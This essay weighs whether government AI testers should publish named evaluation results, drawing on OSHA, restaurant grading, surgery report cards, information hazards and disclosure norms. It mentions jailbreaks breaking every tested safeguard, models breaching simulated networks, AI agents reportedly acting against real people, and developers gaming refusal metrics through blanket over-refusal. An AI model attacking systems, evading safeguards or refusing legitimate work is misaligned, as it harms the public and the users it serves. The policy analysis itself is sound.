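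The result held up in several checks. When Johnson moved the cutoff to arbitrary amounts, the effect disappeared. Before 2009, he found an effect at $40,000 in the two regions that already used that cutoff, but none in the others. Firms in other industries did not react at any distance. Neighbours in the same industry also had fewer accidents that killed a worker or put at least three in hospital, which trigger an automatic inspection. The accident result is statistically weaker, but it matters more because deaths are hard to hide.

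Johnson gave two reasons to doubt that firms respond to a story about a neighbour only because it reminds managers that OSHA might fine them too, rather than because of the naming itself. First, neighbours did not concentrate on the faults described in the press release, which they would have done if they expected OSHA to look for those next. Second, the named sites seemed to improve more than sites with similar fines and no publicity, even though the named sites already knew about OSHA's inspections. He called the second result only suggestive because the sample was small, so it is weak evidence.

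Johnson thought the pressure came from workers, because firms improved only in places where unions were strong, whether or not the firm itself was unionised. Customers can apply pressure too. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson worked, reported that Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA issued a press release about the manufacturer. A former head of OSHA recalled company lawyers telling him that their clients worried more about a press release than about a fine.

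OSHA issued its press releases under agency policy, as AISI does its named reports, and later cut them back. It issued 470 in 2016 and just under 160 in 2018, according to The Nation's *Declining Federal Oversight of Workplace Safety Could Have Fatal Consequences*. The releases seem to have stopped for a time after 16 January 2025. Humber wrote that OSHA had not issued one since that date in *When OSHA stops talking, workers pay the price*, an opinion piece on a Canadian employment law site.

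### Restaurant grades and the disputed 20%

Los Angeles County's restaurant grades are probably the best-known success story for publishing inspections, though researchers now dispute an important part of it. In November 1997 a local television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. The county's inspectors had long scored restaurants without telling diners, but from 16 January 1998 they gave each restaurant they inspected a grade card. Cities within the county could decide whether to make restaurants display the card, and they adopted the requirement at different times.

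*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that restaurant hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B, although a restaurant's score had made no difference to its revenue before the cards. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. The fall in admissions is important evidence because inspectors could have raised the scores just by grading more generously.

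Scores improved nearly as much where displaying the card was optional. This fits Prescott's argument about silence, since diners may assume the worst about a restaurant that hides its grade. But the restaurants may also have expected their city to make display compulsory soon, as most cities did.

Sixteen years later, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, re-examined the fall in hospital admissions. Jin and Leslie had used data from 1995 to 1999, and the new study went back to 1983. The longer record showed that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had peaked in southern California in 1994, and that admissions were already falling when grading began. When the researchers applied the original method to the other southern Californian counties, none of which had changed its restaurant grading, they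 found the same apparent effect.

In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) agreed that the fall in Los Angeles was not significant compared with the rest of southern California, though it was large compared with the centre and north of the state. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too.

Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, thought it implausible that grading caused the decline in illness. The decline had begun in 1994 and was as fast in the other counties as in Los Angeles, even in early 1998, when few Los Angeles restaurants had yet been inspected for a grade card. The outbreak seemed to have come mainly from the eggs of one large ranch, and the state had tightened its rules for egg producers in response.

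The critics' argument is stronger, and the 20% should not count as evidence that naming makes people safer. The critics did not re-examine the scores or the revenue, so the finding that diners respond to grades still stands. It is less certain that the kitchens became cleaner. The Transparency Policy Project describes research by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring by inspectors in New York.

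Some evidence from New York City is more encouraging. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reported that salmonella infections there fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state in the five years after grading began. But like the Los Angeles study, this compares one city with its surroundings, so other changes in the city at the same time may have contributed to the decline.

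### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery in December 1990 and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The two states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were. Early studies, almost all of them from New York, found large improvements in the quality of care.

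A surgeon can also lower her death rate by refusing the patients most likely to die. Suppose, as a made-up example, that she operates on 80 patients who each have a 2% chance of dying and 20 who each have a 12% chance. If she turns away the riskier 20, her expected death rate falls from 4% to 2%, although her operations are no better than before. Adjusting for risk would correct this only if the state's database recorded what made those 20 patients riskier, and a surgeon usually knows things about her patients that the database doesn't record.

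*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) avoided the problem by following elderly Americans who had a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had surgery, so surgeons' choice of patients didn't affect who was studied. It compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states.

Among patients who had bypass surgery, deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point, broadly in line with the earlier studies. Results were worse among all heart attack patients. Healthier patients had more bypass operations, with little benefit. Among patients who had been in hospital in the previous year, the chance of returning with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points on a base of 9.4%, and the chance of another heart attack rose by about 0.5 points on a base of 5.5%. In an earlier survey, 63% of cardiac surgeons said the report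 cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

The report cards also did some good, since teaching hospitals took on a growing share of the sickest patients. The researchers cautioned that they had at most four years of data and that the long-run effects might be better. But during those years, the sickest patients did worse while the published number improved.

### What made naming work

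The OSHA study has the strongest evidence that naming improved safety, and the surgery study has the strongest evidence of harm. Differences between the three schemes help explain these results.

| What the regulator published | What the firm could fix | Who could act on it | How to look better without improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA press releases | Specific hazards, such as missing guardrails | Workers in places with strong unions; business customers | Hide hazards, though not deaths |
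| Restaurant grades | Kitchen hygiene | Diners, who saw the card at the door | Benefit from a lenient inspector |
| Surgery death rates | Surgical care | Patients, referring doctors, insurers | Turn away the sickest patients |

Weak safeguards on an AI model are like a missing guardrail, in that the developer may be able to fix them. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can block a jailbreak after a tester describes it. If the report instead finds that the model is good at hacking, the developer has nothing to repair, though it can limit who uses the model, and it may be happy to see the finding published. Weak safeguards are hard to fix in an open-weight model, because the developer can't change copies that people have already downloaded.

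Companies and governments that pay for access to an AI model can change suppliers, as Starbucks did, if an evaluation report names the model and appears before they sign a contract. But the people whom criminals might attack with the model's help are often not its customers, and they have even less leverage over the developer than non-union workers have over their employer.

Choosing what to measure is the hardest part, because AI developers could improve their published results much as the surgeons did, by turning people away. Suppose a government publishes the share of harmful biology requests that a model answers. A developer could cut that share from 28% to 5% by making its model refuse every question that mentions a virus, but the model would then also refuse medical students. Dranove and colleagues detected the surgeons' behavior by counting patients who never had surgery. AI testers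 could similarly publish the share of legitimate requests a model refuses alongside the share of harmful ones it answers.

OSHA also kept its $40,000 cutoff secret, so firms had no reason to negotiate a fine down to $39,000, and Johnson found no sign that they had. A government testing AI models could easily lose this advantage by publishing a pass mark, because developers would then know exactly how much to improve and on which tasks. Leslie worried about this outside restaurants too, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), warning that health insurers, if graded, might change their behaviour to get the best grade even where the criteria were not ideal.

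### How AI developers have responded

For AI developers the evidence comes from individual cases, and no publication rule like OSHA's separates the effect of naming from everything else.

The UK government says developers fix what AISI finds. In Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described the institute's role as working with developers to find vulnerabilities "and fix them before they are widely used". AISI took longer to find universal jailbreaks in newer models, which is consistent with developers repairing the faults it reported, but they could also have improved their safeguards without its help. Because AISI withheld the models' names, outsiders can't match a particular improvement to a particular report.

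The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a less encouraging case, because Anthropic released it after receiving the two governments' findings on its weak safeguards. Other developers' models had the same weakness, so a delay would have cost Anthropic sales without making jailbreaks much harder to obtain. The case shows that a private warning does not oblige a developer to fix a problem before release.

Developers have become more willing to report governments' findings about their models. OpenAI left these findings out of its system card for o1, but by the summer of 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were listing vulnerabilities that AISI had found. Buyers can now learn from a developer's own report about specific faults that a government found in a model, though the developer still decides which faults to list and how to describe them.

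Anthropic and OpenAI were also still supplying models to AISI in 2026, after it had named each of them in several reports. The best test so far of whether a developer will withdraw access after criticism is AISI's unflattering September 2026 report on the unauthorised attacks by GPT-6 Astra. In December AISI published results for a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, with the cyber safeguards turned off, which OpenAI must have arranged. OpenAI may have agreed to this before September, but it evidently did not cut AISI off in response to the report. In the model of voluntary access, this would mean that an adverse finding harms a developer less than the test benefits it, or that refusing would look worse.

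Access to a model can be slow for reasons that have little to do with whether an agency names firms. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited months for Mythos 5, while AISI got Mythos Preview almost at once. If developers delayed access mainly because they feared publicity, AISI should have waited longer than ENISA.

For US testers, a lack of legal authority is a more basic problem than hostility. The publication Transformer pointed out that neither the federal government nor the leading AI companies have any legal duty to listen to CAISI. A developer can ignore a CAISI finding that it disagrees with or finds inconvenient, whereas OSHA's press releases came with a fine and a list of legal violations.

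DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai can't punish CAISI by withdrawing access to their open-weight models, but CAISI's reports probably have less effect on them. Moonshot had four days between the Kimi K3 assessment and its own deadline for releasing the weights, enough time to postpone the release but hardly enough to rebuild the safeguards. Customers may also discount CAISI's reports because they single out Chinese models, which would reduce the commercial pressure on the companies to respond.

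A developer's response is most likely to appear in its next model. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, four weeks after CAISI published its mixed findings on GLM-5.2's safeguards. CAISI has assessed both models, so a reader could compare the two reports to see whether the safeguards improved. But four weeks is a short time to change a model, and any improvement might have begun before the first report came out.

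### Private reports and public names

Governments may well get more faults fixed by reporting them privately. A tester can give the developer a working jailbreak that would be unsafe to publish. The developer can fix the fault before release, while no customer is at risk, and has less reason to regret allowing the test. Prescott's argument about candour in banks supports this view.

When an evaluator doesn't publicly name a model, outsiders can't tell whether the developer fixes the problems found in testing. In 2024 AISI told the developer of a model it called Green that the model had answered up to 28% of one set of harmful questions without any jailbreak. The developer may have fixed this within a week or ignored it, and customers can't ask because they don't know whose model Green was.

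Hospital research gives a reason to doubt that private results influence behavior as much as published ones. *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012), a post on the blog Healthcare Economist, reviewed the work of Dranove and colleagues and a later paper by Chen and Meinecke. It concluded that report cards improve quality and affect the selection of patients only when the public sees them. On this reading, publicity creates both an incentive to improve and a temptation to cheat. This is one blogger's interpretation, and the Dranove study found that patients were worse off on balance.

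OSHA's experience is more directly relevant to the choice between reporting privately and publishing. Firms just below its cutoff for publicity received a fine and what amounts to a private report, so the study compares private reporting alone with private reporting followed by publicity. Adding publicity worked much better. Most of the measured gain came from neighbouring firms, which would not have learned about a private letter to another firm. AI has only a few leading developers, and each presumably reads what a government publishes about the others. AISI could privately warn all of them about a common fault without naming anyone, but that would not make them fear similar publicity.

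However, OSHA can enter a workplace without depending on the firm's goodwill, so the study measured the benefits of naming where the regulator could not lose access as a result. Protecting access is the strongest argument for private reporting. The European Commission is in a similar position to OSHA because it can fine a developer for refusing access. AISI and CAISI depend on developers' goodwill except when they test open-weight models, so they can't assume that naming would work as well for them.

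Governments can combine private reporting with publication. OSHA gave every firm its findings privately before it told the newspapers. An AI tester could report a fault to the developer, allow a fixed period for repairs, test again and then publish the named result, including whether the repair worked. The developer would keep most of the advantages of a private report, and its customers would learn how it had responded. AISI has shown that it can retest quickly, since it published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview within five weeks of its first report.

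None of the AI cases compares developers that a government named with developers that it told privately about similar faults. AISI has named only some of the models it tested, so it could make that comparison from its own files by measuring how long each jailbreak kept working after it told the developer. It could publish an average for each group without identifying the unnamed models. The comparison would mislead if AISI tends to name the developers that cooperate most, because those might fix their faults faster anyway. OSHA largely avoided this problem by choosing which firms to name based on the size of their fines. AISI would need a similar rule, such as naming every model whose safeguards fail within a set number of hours.

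## What a published evaluation can give away

A report on an AI model may contain details that somebody can use to attack the public, unlike an OSHA press release about a missing guardrail. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom 2011) catalogues risks like this, in which the harm comes from spreading true information. Better testing doesn't remove such a hazard, and a more accurate report can be more dangerous than a vague one.

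Several of Bostrom's types apply to AI evaluations:

- A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. Knowing that something is possible can be enough to make a capable group try it.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already public. An attacker has countless ways of doing harm to choose from, and a warning can shorten the search.
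- A signalling hazard comes from what a message reveals about its sender.
- An enemy hazard is any gain in knowledge that makes an adversary stronger.

Testers rarely publish a working attack, so attention hazards are the more common worry. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two historical examples. When governments renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that Western powers thought the weapons useful, and went on to develop and use its own. American worry about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to start a bioterror programme. A general warning that AI models can help attackers probably adds little now, because developers have been giving the same warning for years, but a warning about a particular model and task could still add something.

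### How much a reader gains

Lewis and colleagues judge a piece of information by how much more harm it makes possible than what is already widely available. For an AI model, what is already available includes the developer's system card and the model itself, which anyone can pay to use or, if it is open-weight, download.

| What the report reveals | Gain to an attacker if the model is closed | Gain if it is open-weight |
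|---|---|---|
| The model is useful for a harmful task | Small if the system card covers the task | Small for cyber attacks, larger for biology |
| Which model is best at the task | Saves a search; largest when the answer is a surprise | The same, and the developer can't cut off access later |
| Where safeguards are weak | Large until the developer fixes them | Small, since users can remove the safeguards |
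| What the test contains | Depends on the questions; large for some biology | The same |
| What the government knows | Mostly of interest to other states | The same |

Cyber and biology differ mainly in how quickly an attacker can check a model's advice. Someone attacking a practice system finds out at once whether the attack worked, so anyone with a downloaded model can roughly measure its skill. Someone with no training who asks for laboratory instructions can't tell whether they are good, and finding out might take weeks and a laboratory. If a government reported that a named model's instructions were sound, it would give that person the check they lack, even if they already had the model. AISI avoided this problem by not naming the model when it reported that AI had helped novices write instructions for recovering a virus.

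The risk of publishing also depends on who the likely attackers are. Lewis and colleagues note that only something like a state can build a nuclear weapon, however much others know, while one person can exploit a flaw in a banking program. If the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, a government can share easily discovered facts widely, because those attackers would find them anyway. Publishing the same facts may help attackers who are many and unskilled, since most of them might not find even these on their own. Cybercrime has many unskilled attackers, so publishing a named model's cyber results can do harm. But it also has many defenders, and a company that reads the results can repair its systems that week. Few readers could do anything as practical with a named model's biology score, and a government can tell most of them privately. If it does that instead of publishing, the public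 loses a way to judge whether the developer should have released the model.

Rankings save an attacker from searching for the most useful model. Suppose, with invented figures, that an amateur can choose among ten models, and only one gives reliable help with a dangerous task. If he can't judge the answers, he has a 10% chance of picking the right one. He would learn from an anonymised result that the search is worthwhile, but his chance would stay the same, whereas a result that named the model would raise it to 100%.

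A real attacker would do better than 10% by picking the most advanced model he could get. So a result that names the model helps him most when it is unexpected, for instance when a small, cheap model does as well as the leading ones. Unfortunately, customers and regulators also learn the most from such results.

Publishing safeguard failures is riskier when the model is closed. A report that names a weak closed model spares attackers the failed attempts, and perhaps the suspended accounts, it would otherwise take to find one. The same finding about an open-weight model helps attackers little, since they can bypass the safeguards on their own machines, but it is useful to a company planning to build a product on the model. CAISI therefore has a defensible reason to publish the safeguard failures of Chinese open-weight models before those of closed American ones. That reason no longer holds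 once the closed model's developer has fixed the fault, and it never applied to OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is open-weight.

Publishing a test's questions can make it less reliable for testing later models, so AISI kept some of its puzzles private. Max Fenkell, an executive at Scale AI, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, and that DualChem's builders had therefore made sure that models had never seen its questions. Biology questions may also be dangerous in themselves. Experts tend to write them about the steps that stop amateurs, so a full set with answers would list the obstacles and explain how to get past them.

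Techniques for getting the best performance out of a model are sensitive for a similar reason. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but cautions that sharing methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive. A closed model's developer may be able to block such a method after it is published, but nobody can block it on copies of an open-weight model.

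Finally, other states can learn from a report what the testers can measure and, from what it omits, what they may have missed. If an agency normally published biology scores but left them out for one model, readers would suspect that the model had done alarmingly well. AISI avoided this in 2024 by leaving its biology findings out of both joint reports, so the omission revealed nothing about either model.

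### Telling the developer first

Security researchers who find a flaw in a company's software have a routine for this problem, usually called coordinated disclosure. They tell the company privately, give it a fixed time to repair the flaw, and then publish. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally allows 90 days. Without a deadline, the company could postpone publication indefinitely and would have little reason to hurry.

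*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop, draws the same comparison. Disclosure helps people prepare and hold the responsible parties to account, but too much detail helps attackers. Participants favoured sharing general insights widely and reserving detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. They also wanted legal protection for firms that disclose, because fear of being sued gives firms a strong reason to keep quiet.

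The software routine suits a jailbreak on a closed model very well. It suits other findings less well:

- When a model is simply good at hacking, the people who need time to prepare are its potential victims, and publication is how they find out.
- Once an open-weight model is out, waiting 90 days would only keep users uninformed. The useful time to publish is before the release, as AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3.
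- Delay makes findings stale. At AISI's February 2026 estimate of a doubling every 4.7 months, the length of cyber task that models can complete would grow by about half in 90 days.

A developer that sees a draft may also try to change it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes terms for evaluators working inside a developer's offices. These terms would also suit a government. The developer would see the report before publication and have a narrow right to black out sensitive information. The evaluators would keep editorial control, so the developer could not remove a finding for being unfavourable, and they would state whether the missing passages affected the report's conclusions. The developer would then publish its own response, with a plan for the recommendations it accepted.

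### Leaving things out

To understand a score, most readers need to know how many questions there were, how hard they were and how the testers marked the answers. They seldom need to see the dangerous questions, but withholding them can stop other experts from catching a mistake.

Lewis and colleagues described a case from 2013, when researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. The researchers withheld the genetic sequence from their publication so that nobody could use it to make the toxin, but this also limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples of the bacterium, their tests contradicted the claims that the toxin was new and that existing antitoxins did not work against it. An AI tester that reports an alarming biology result without sharing the evidence with anyone could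 make a similar mistake and never find out.

Instead of withholding scores entirely, a tester can publish them as ranges. Suppose three models score 52%, 55% and 58% on a sensitive test, and the tester reports only that all three fall between 50% and 60%. An attacker can't tell which is best, and a customer loses almost nothing, because differences that small on a short test are often due to chance. Ranges work badly when one model is far ahead, because it will be alone in the top range and an attacker can still identify it.

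A classified annex limits the detail to readers with clearance. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) does something similar for defence. On 24 September 2026 it issued a classified report on munitions and made public only the title, number and date, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. The title mentioned "persistent shortages", so an adversary could learn something even from that notice. GAO later published a report on the same subject, which recommended a single plan for munitions and an office to carry it out, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Needs Overarching Munitions Plan, GAO Says*.

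American biologists have mostly lacked such a middle way. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that, under a policy dating from 1985, the results of fundamental research were either open or classified, "and nothing in between". Given that choice, journals have almost always published in full. In 2011 a government advisory board recommended against publishing two papers on making a deadly bird flu virus spread between mammals, but one of the researchers had already presented his work at a conference.

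Lewis and colleagues warned that imposing secrecy late can be worse than not imposing it at all, because the public argument draws attention to the information and shows attackers which approaches experts fear. They advised researchers to judge the hazard before starting the work. An AI tester can do this easily, since it chooses its own questions. Deciding in advance what to withhold also gives the tester less room to suppress a result because it is embarrassing.

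### A reporting standard for chemistry and biology

The most detailed attempt to combine openness with caution is STREAM, a reporting standard. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew it up with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria for reporting a chemical or biological benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. They cover the danger the test is about, how the testers built and marked the benchmark, the model's version and safeguards, the scores and their uncertainty, how people did on the same test, and the testers' conclusions. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing for each criterion.

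Some of the criteria would force testers to be clearer about what a score means. For full marks, a report must state which scores would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether the testers chose those thresholds before running the test. In one of the standard's example answers, a score below 60% is strong evidence that a model can't troubleshoot laboratory work like an expert, while a score of 60% or more is only weak evidence that it can, so further tests are needed.

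The standard also shows how much a tester can remove. It requires a report to include an example question, and its sample entry blacks out the name of the pathogen and about 1,000 words of procedure. Readers can still see the kind of task, the length of the model's answer, and that the question was of about average difficulty for the test.

If even a redacted version would be dangerous, the developer can give the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. The developer then loses no marks for the omission. The statement has to come from outside the organization that wrote the report, so an institute publishing its own evaluation needs another independent body to provide one. AISI and CAISI could do this for each other.

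STREAM grades only the reporting, so a report on a badly designed test of a dangerous model could get full marks if it described the test well enough for experts to see its flaws. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied STREAM to three developers' reports from the spring of 2025, and noted that several developers already shared many details with national institutes. A government that adopted STREAM could publish more of what it already holds without creating new information for an attacker to find.

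### When harmless details add up

All these practices assume that a tester can judge whether each detail is safe to publish on its own. Intelligence agencies have long objected that an adversary can combine harmless details into something harmful, and the Pentagon recently used this argument to justify withdrawing test results that had been public for years.

The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether weapons work before the military buys them in bulk. On 30 July 2026 its director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), the Pentagon said that adversaries could use AI to turn "disparate, unclassified data points into highly detailed vulnerability profiles". Readers now need a military access card, which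 the government issues only after an FBI background check.

The argument is sound in principle. Suppose an attacker lacks five pieces of information and has a 50% chance of working out each one. His chance of getting all five is about 3%. Publishing one piece raises it to about 6%, which an official might reasonably accept. After four publications it is 50%, and after the fifth it is 100%. Each publication doubles his chance, but the early increases look negligible. Lewis and colleagues similarly wrote that a piece of the puzzle is less hazardous when more of the other pieces are unknown. The hardest piece matters most. If the attacker had only a 1% chance of finding it, publishing it would multiply his chance of success by 100.

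The Pentagon is probably also right that AI has made old documents easier to combine. Someone could likewise collect every evaluation report by AISI, CAISI and the developers and ask a model which system to use for a particular crime.

But most findings in an AI evaluation are not pieces of this kind. A score of 32% on a hacking test helps an attacker choose a tool, but it doesn't supply any step of an attack, and more scores are of little use to him once he has chosen. Test questions, techniques for drawing out dangerous abilities and descriptions of how safeguards failed are much more like pieces of a puzzle, and they belong in an annex.

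The combined-information argument can justify hiding anything, because any fact might be dangerous together with some other fact. An official who relies on the argument never has to say which one. Bostrom, who took information hazards seriously, noted that secrecy policies have often served special interests, and that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders say their dealings must stay hidden.

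Sceptics can point to several facts in the Pentagon case. Any serious adversary could have copied the reports at any time in 25 years. The Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found that the files were still on the department's website on 17 August, because officials had removed only the links. POGO (2026) has since published copies. DOT&E could also already protect its most sensitive findings by putting them in classified reports. Its *Executive Summary* for the 2024 fiscal year lists a classified annual assessment of missile defence among its products.

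Critics suspect another motive. The department had cut the testing office's staff from 126 to 30, and earlier in 2026 officials had blocked the public version of GAO's annual report on the F-35 fighter for the first time in more than 20 years. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense told Military Times it was "suspicious" that officials had gutted the office before proposing a huge increase in military spending. This doesn't prove that the security concern was insincere, but it does show that the people who invoked it also stood to gain from less scrutiny. A government would too if it had approved an AI model that later did badly in the government's own tests.

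The law did not prevent the removal either. One statute requires DOT&E to write an annual report that can be distributed without restrictions, and another requires the Pentagon to post such reports online. Greg Williams of POGO told reporters that he didn't see how officials could avoid these requirements without going to Congress. Officials also took the reports down briefly after the September 2001 attacks, but they still gave printed copies to news organisations.

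Testers could still withhold dangerous findings if they had to justify each decision. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that a committee sign a five-part form before anyone withholds a finding. The form would state who could misuse the information and how, how likely and how serious the harm is, whether redaction or controlled access would be enough, what level of disclosure the committee chose, and when it will review the decision. A public log would record the type of material withheld, the review date and the names of the committee's members. Others could challenge the decision, or its extension past the review date.

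The date is useful because a tester can release a withheld finding later but can't take back a published one. Under such a rule, an official who relied on combined information would have to tell the committee which other facts he meant.

The Pentagon's public statement covers perhaps two of the five parts. It named foreign adversaries' use of AI as the threat and set a level of access. It did not estimate the harm, explain why redacting some passages would not have been enough, or set a date for reviewing the decision. Officials do not seem to have published any of the five parts for the reported June order that CAISI stop publishing its assessments.

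## Whether readers take a published result as a safety certificate

A published test result can mislead the people who rely on it even if it contains nothing useful to an attacker. Suppose AISI gives one version of a model a fixed budget of tokens and finds that it can't complete a simulated cyber attack. The result applies only to that risk, that version and that level of effort. A reader who hears that the government tested the model and found nothing alarming may conclude that it is safe for any purpose, in every later version, and against attackers who try harder than AISI did. The certificate reading means taking a limited test result as an official statement that a product is safe.

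Mistaking a published result for a safety certificate matters if it changes what people do, for example if a hospital skips its own checks. Raconteur's *What the UK's AI Security Institute means for buyers, not builders* pointed out that AISI does not assess how a model will affect a particular organisation, and that the organisation deploying a model stays responsible for the model's behaviour.

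### How people respond to labels on AI

The closest experimental evidence is on labels that certify an AI system as trustworthy. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, a sample representative by age and gender. Each participant picked one low-stakes use of AI, such as music recommendations, and one high-stakes use, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and rated their trust in each from 0 to 100. Participants then learned about an existing Swiss label, which auditors award on 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. They rated the same two systems again, assuming both had the label.

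The label raised average trust from 49 to 58 for high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes ones. It also made people more willing to use the systems. Its effect was larger for the high-stakes uses, where a mistake would harm the user more.

Some of this trust went beyond what the label covered. In separate interviews with 12 people, some noted that the label included no measure of the AI's accuracy and could lead to "blind trust". In the survey, 71% said they would be more likely to accept a decision from an AI with a label, but 55% agreed that this label addressed their concerns about AI. So at least 15% of participants were more likely to accept an AI's decisions because of a label but did not agree that this one addressed their concerns.

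The survey had no control group, and participants who rated the same system twice may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) avoided this by randomly choosing who saw a label. They described a fictional system called MyJob, which decides which job applicants get an interview, and measured on a seven-point scale how willing people were to use such a system.

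| Participants | Label | Rise in willingness to use the system |
|---|---|---|
| 128, recruited mostly through social media | Simple | 1.1 points |
| 232, recruited the same way | Simple | 2.2 points |
| The same 232 | With a list of seven principles for trustworthy AI | 2.5 points |
| 846, representative of the UK | With the list | About 0.6 points |

The result in the last row is the most reliable and shows the smallest effect. Whether the system screened job applicants or recommended music made no significant difference in that experiment.

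The most worrying result for a testing body is that people trusted MyJob more when they saw the longer label than when they saw the simple one. The longer label named the principles but gave no information about how well MyJob had done on any of them. A government report that lists the areas tested might have a similar effect on readers who never reach the results, though nobody seems to have checked.

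Other studies found weaker effects or none. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals on AI systems generally didn't change people's trust, except among those who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants most wanted verification but understood seals based on it the least. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews several more null results and the idea of a "trust tipping point", above which a label adds nothing because people already trust the system. Readers are therefore most likely to take a published result as a safety certificate when it comes from a government they trust and concerns a new model they know little about.

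The effect may also wear off. In one experiment, 644 participants used an AI to identify bacterial infestations. Certification at first raised their trust and made them less vigilant, but this faded once they had worked with the system, according to a short online summary, OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*. Ordinary customers can learn from experience whether an AI gives accurate answers, but not whether it would help a stranger write malware, because they never see that happen.

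### Whether a warning corrects the reading

In February 2024 AISI wrote that its evaluations were not comprehensive and that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe'". It offered no warranty for its feedback and took no responsibility for developers' decisions to release their models. But these disclaimers are on a general policy page, which few people reading about a particular model in 2026 will have seen.

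AISI states more specific limits in its individual reports. In its comparison of open-weight and closed models, it warned that its simulated networks lacked active defenders, and that the result was "not predictive" of whether open-weight models would match the latest jumps by closed ones. CAISI's reports on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 include similar caveats. Experts can use these caveats to judge how far to trust a number, but most readers would have to work out for themselves that the model might still be dangerous.

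The best recent evidence on warnings comes from research on a different problem, AI systems that flatter their users. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared no label with three labels of increasing severity in a preregistered experiment with 2,610 people. The mildest disclosed only that the system was an AI, the second that it was sycophantic, and the strongest also described the impact of sycophancy. The mildest label had no detectable effect. The two stronger labels lowered trust in the system's performance by 0.11 standard deviations and moral trust in it by 0.16 to 0.18, but had little effect on how far people followed its advice.

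A fall of 0.18 standard deviations would move an average person to about the 43rd percentile of those who saw no warning. The 9-point rise in trust that Scharowski and colleagues measured is larger, at about 0.3 standard deviations of the original ratings. The two studies differ in almost every respect, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a warning may be too weak to cancel the effect of an official mark.

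Readers also take narrow labels to mean more than they do. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes an experiment by Altay and Gilardi in which labelling news headlines as AI-generated made people trust them less, even when the headlines were true. Participants had assumed that AI wrote the whole text.

### Two reports and their headlines

AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 found that testers had broken all the safeguards, although some were taking much longer to break.

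The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, acknowledged in a subordinate clause that "every system tested remains vulnerable to some form of bypass", then said that "huge strides are being made". It also reported "a roughly 40-fold improvement" in the time needed to find a jailbreak. That figure seems to rest on just two models, one that an expert broke in ten minutes and a later one that took seven hours. Computer Weekly then ran the headline "AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body".

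The headline was true, and the article repeated that every system was vulnerable. But someone who read only the headline would have learned that safeguards were improving, not that all of them had failed. Most of the softening was already in the government's own summary.

Computer Weekly also reported that none of the models AISI tested had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. Eight months later, AI agents in an AISI evaluation took action against real people. The earlier statement may have been accurate for the models and tests of 2025, but it did not apply to the models of 2026.

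In December 2026, by contrast, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* put the fastest run in the headline, though the article explained that the typical run took about 15 hours. It also reported that the models lacked their public safeguards, but it wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra "broke in on the first try" without mentioning that a configuration error had started the models further inside the network than AISI intended. Mathur opened with that distinction and warned that it was easy to miss, but he then described Zero Energy as a small, weakly defended network, which is how AISI had described its easier predecessor.

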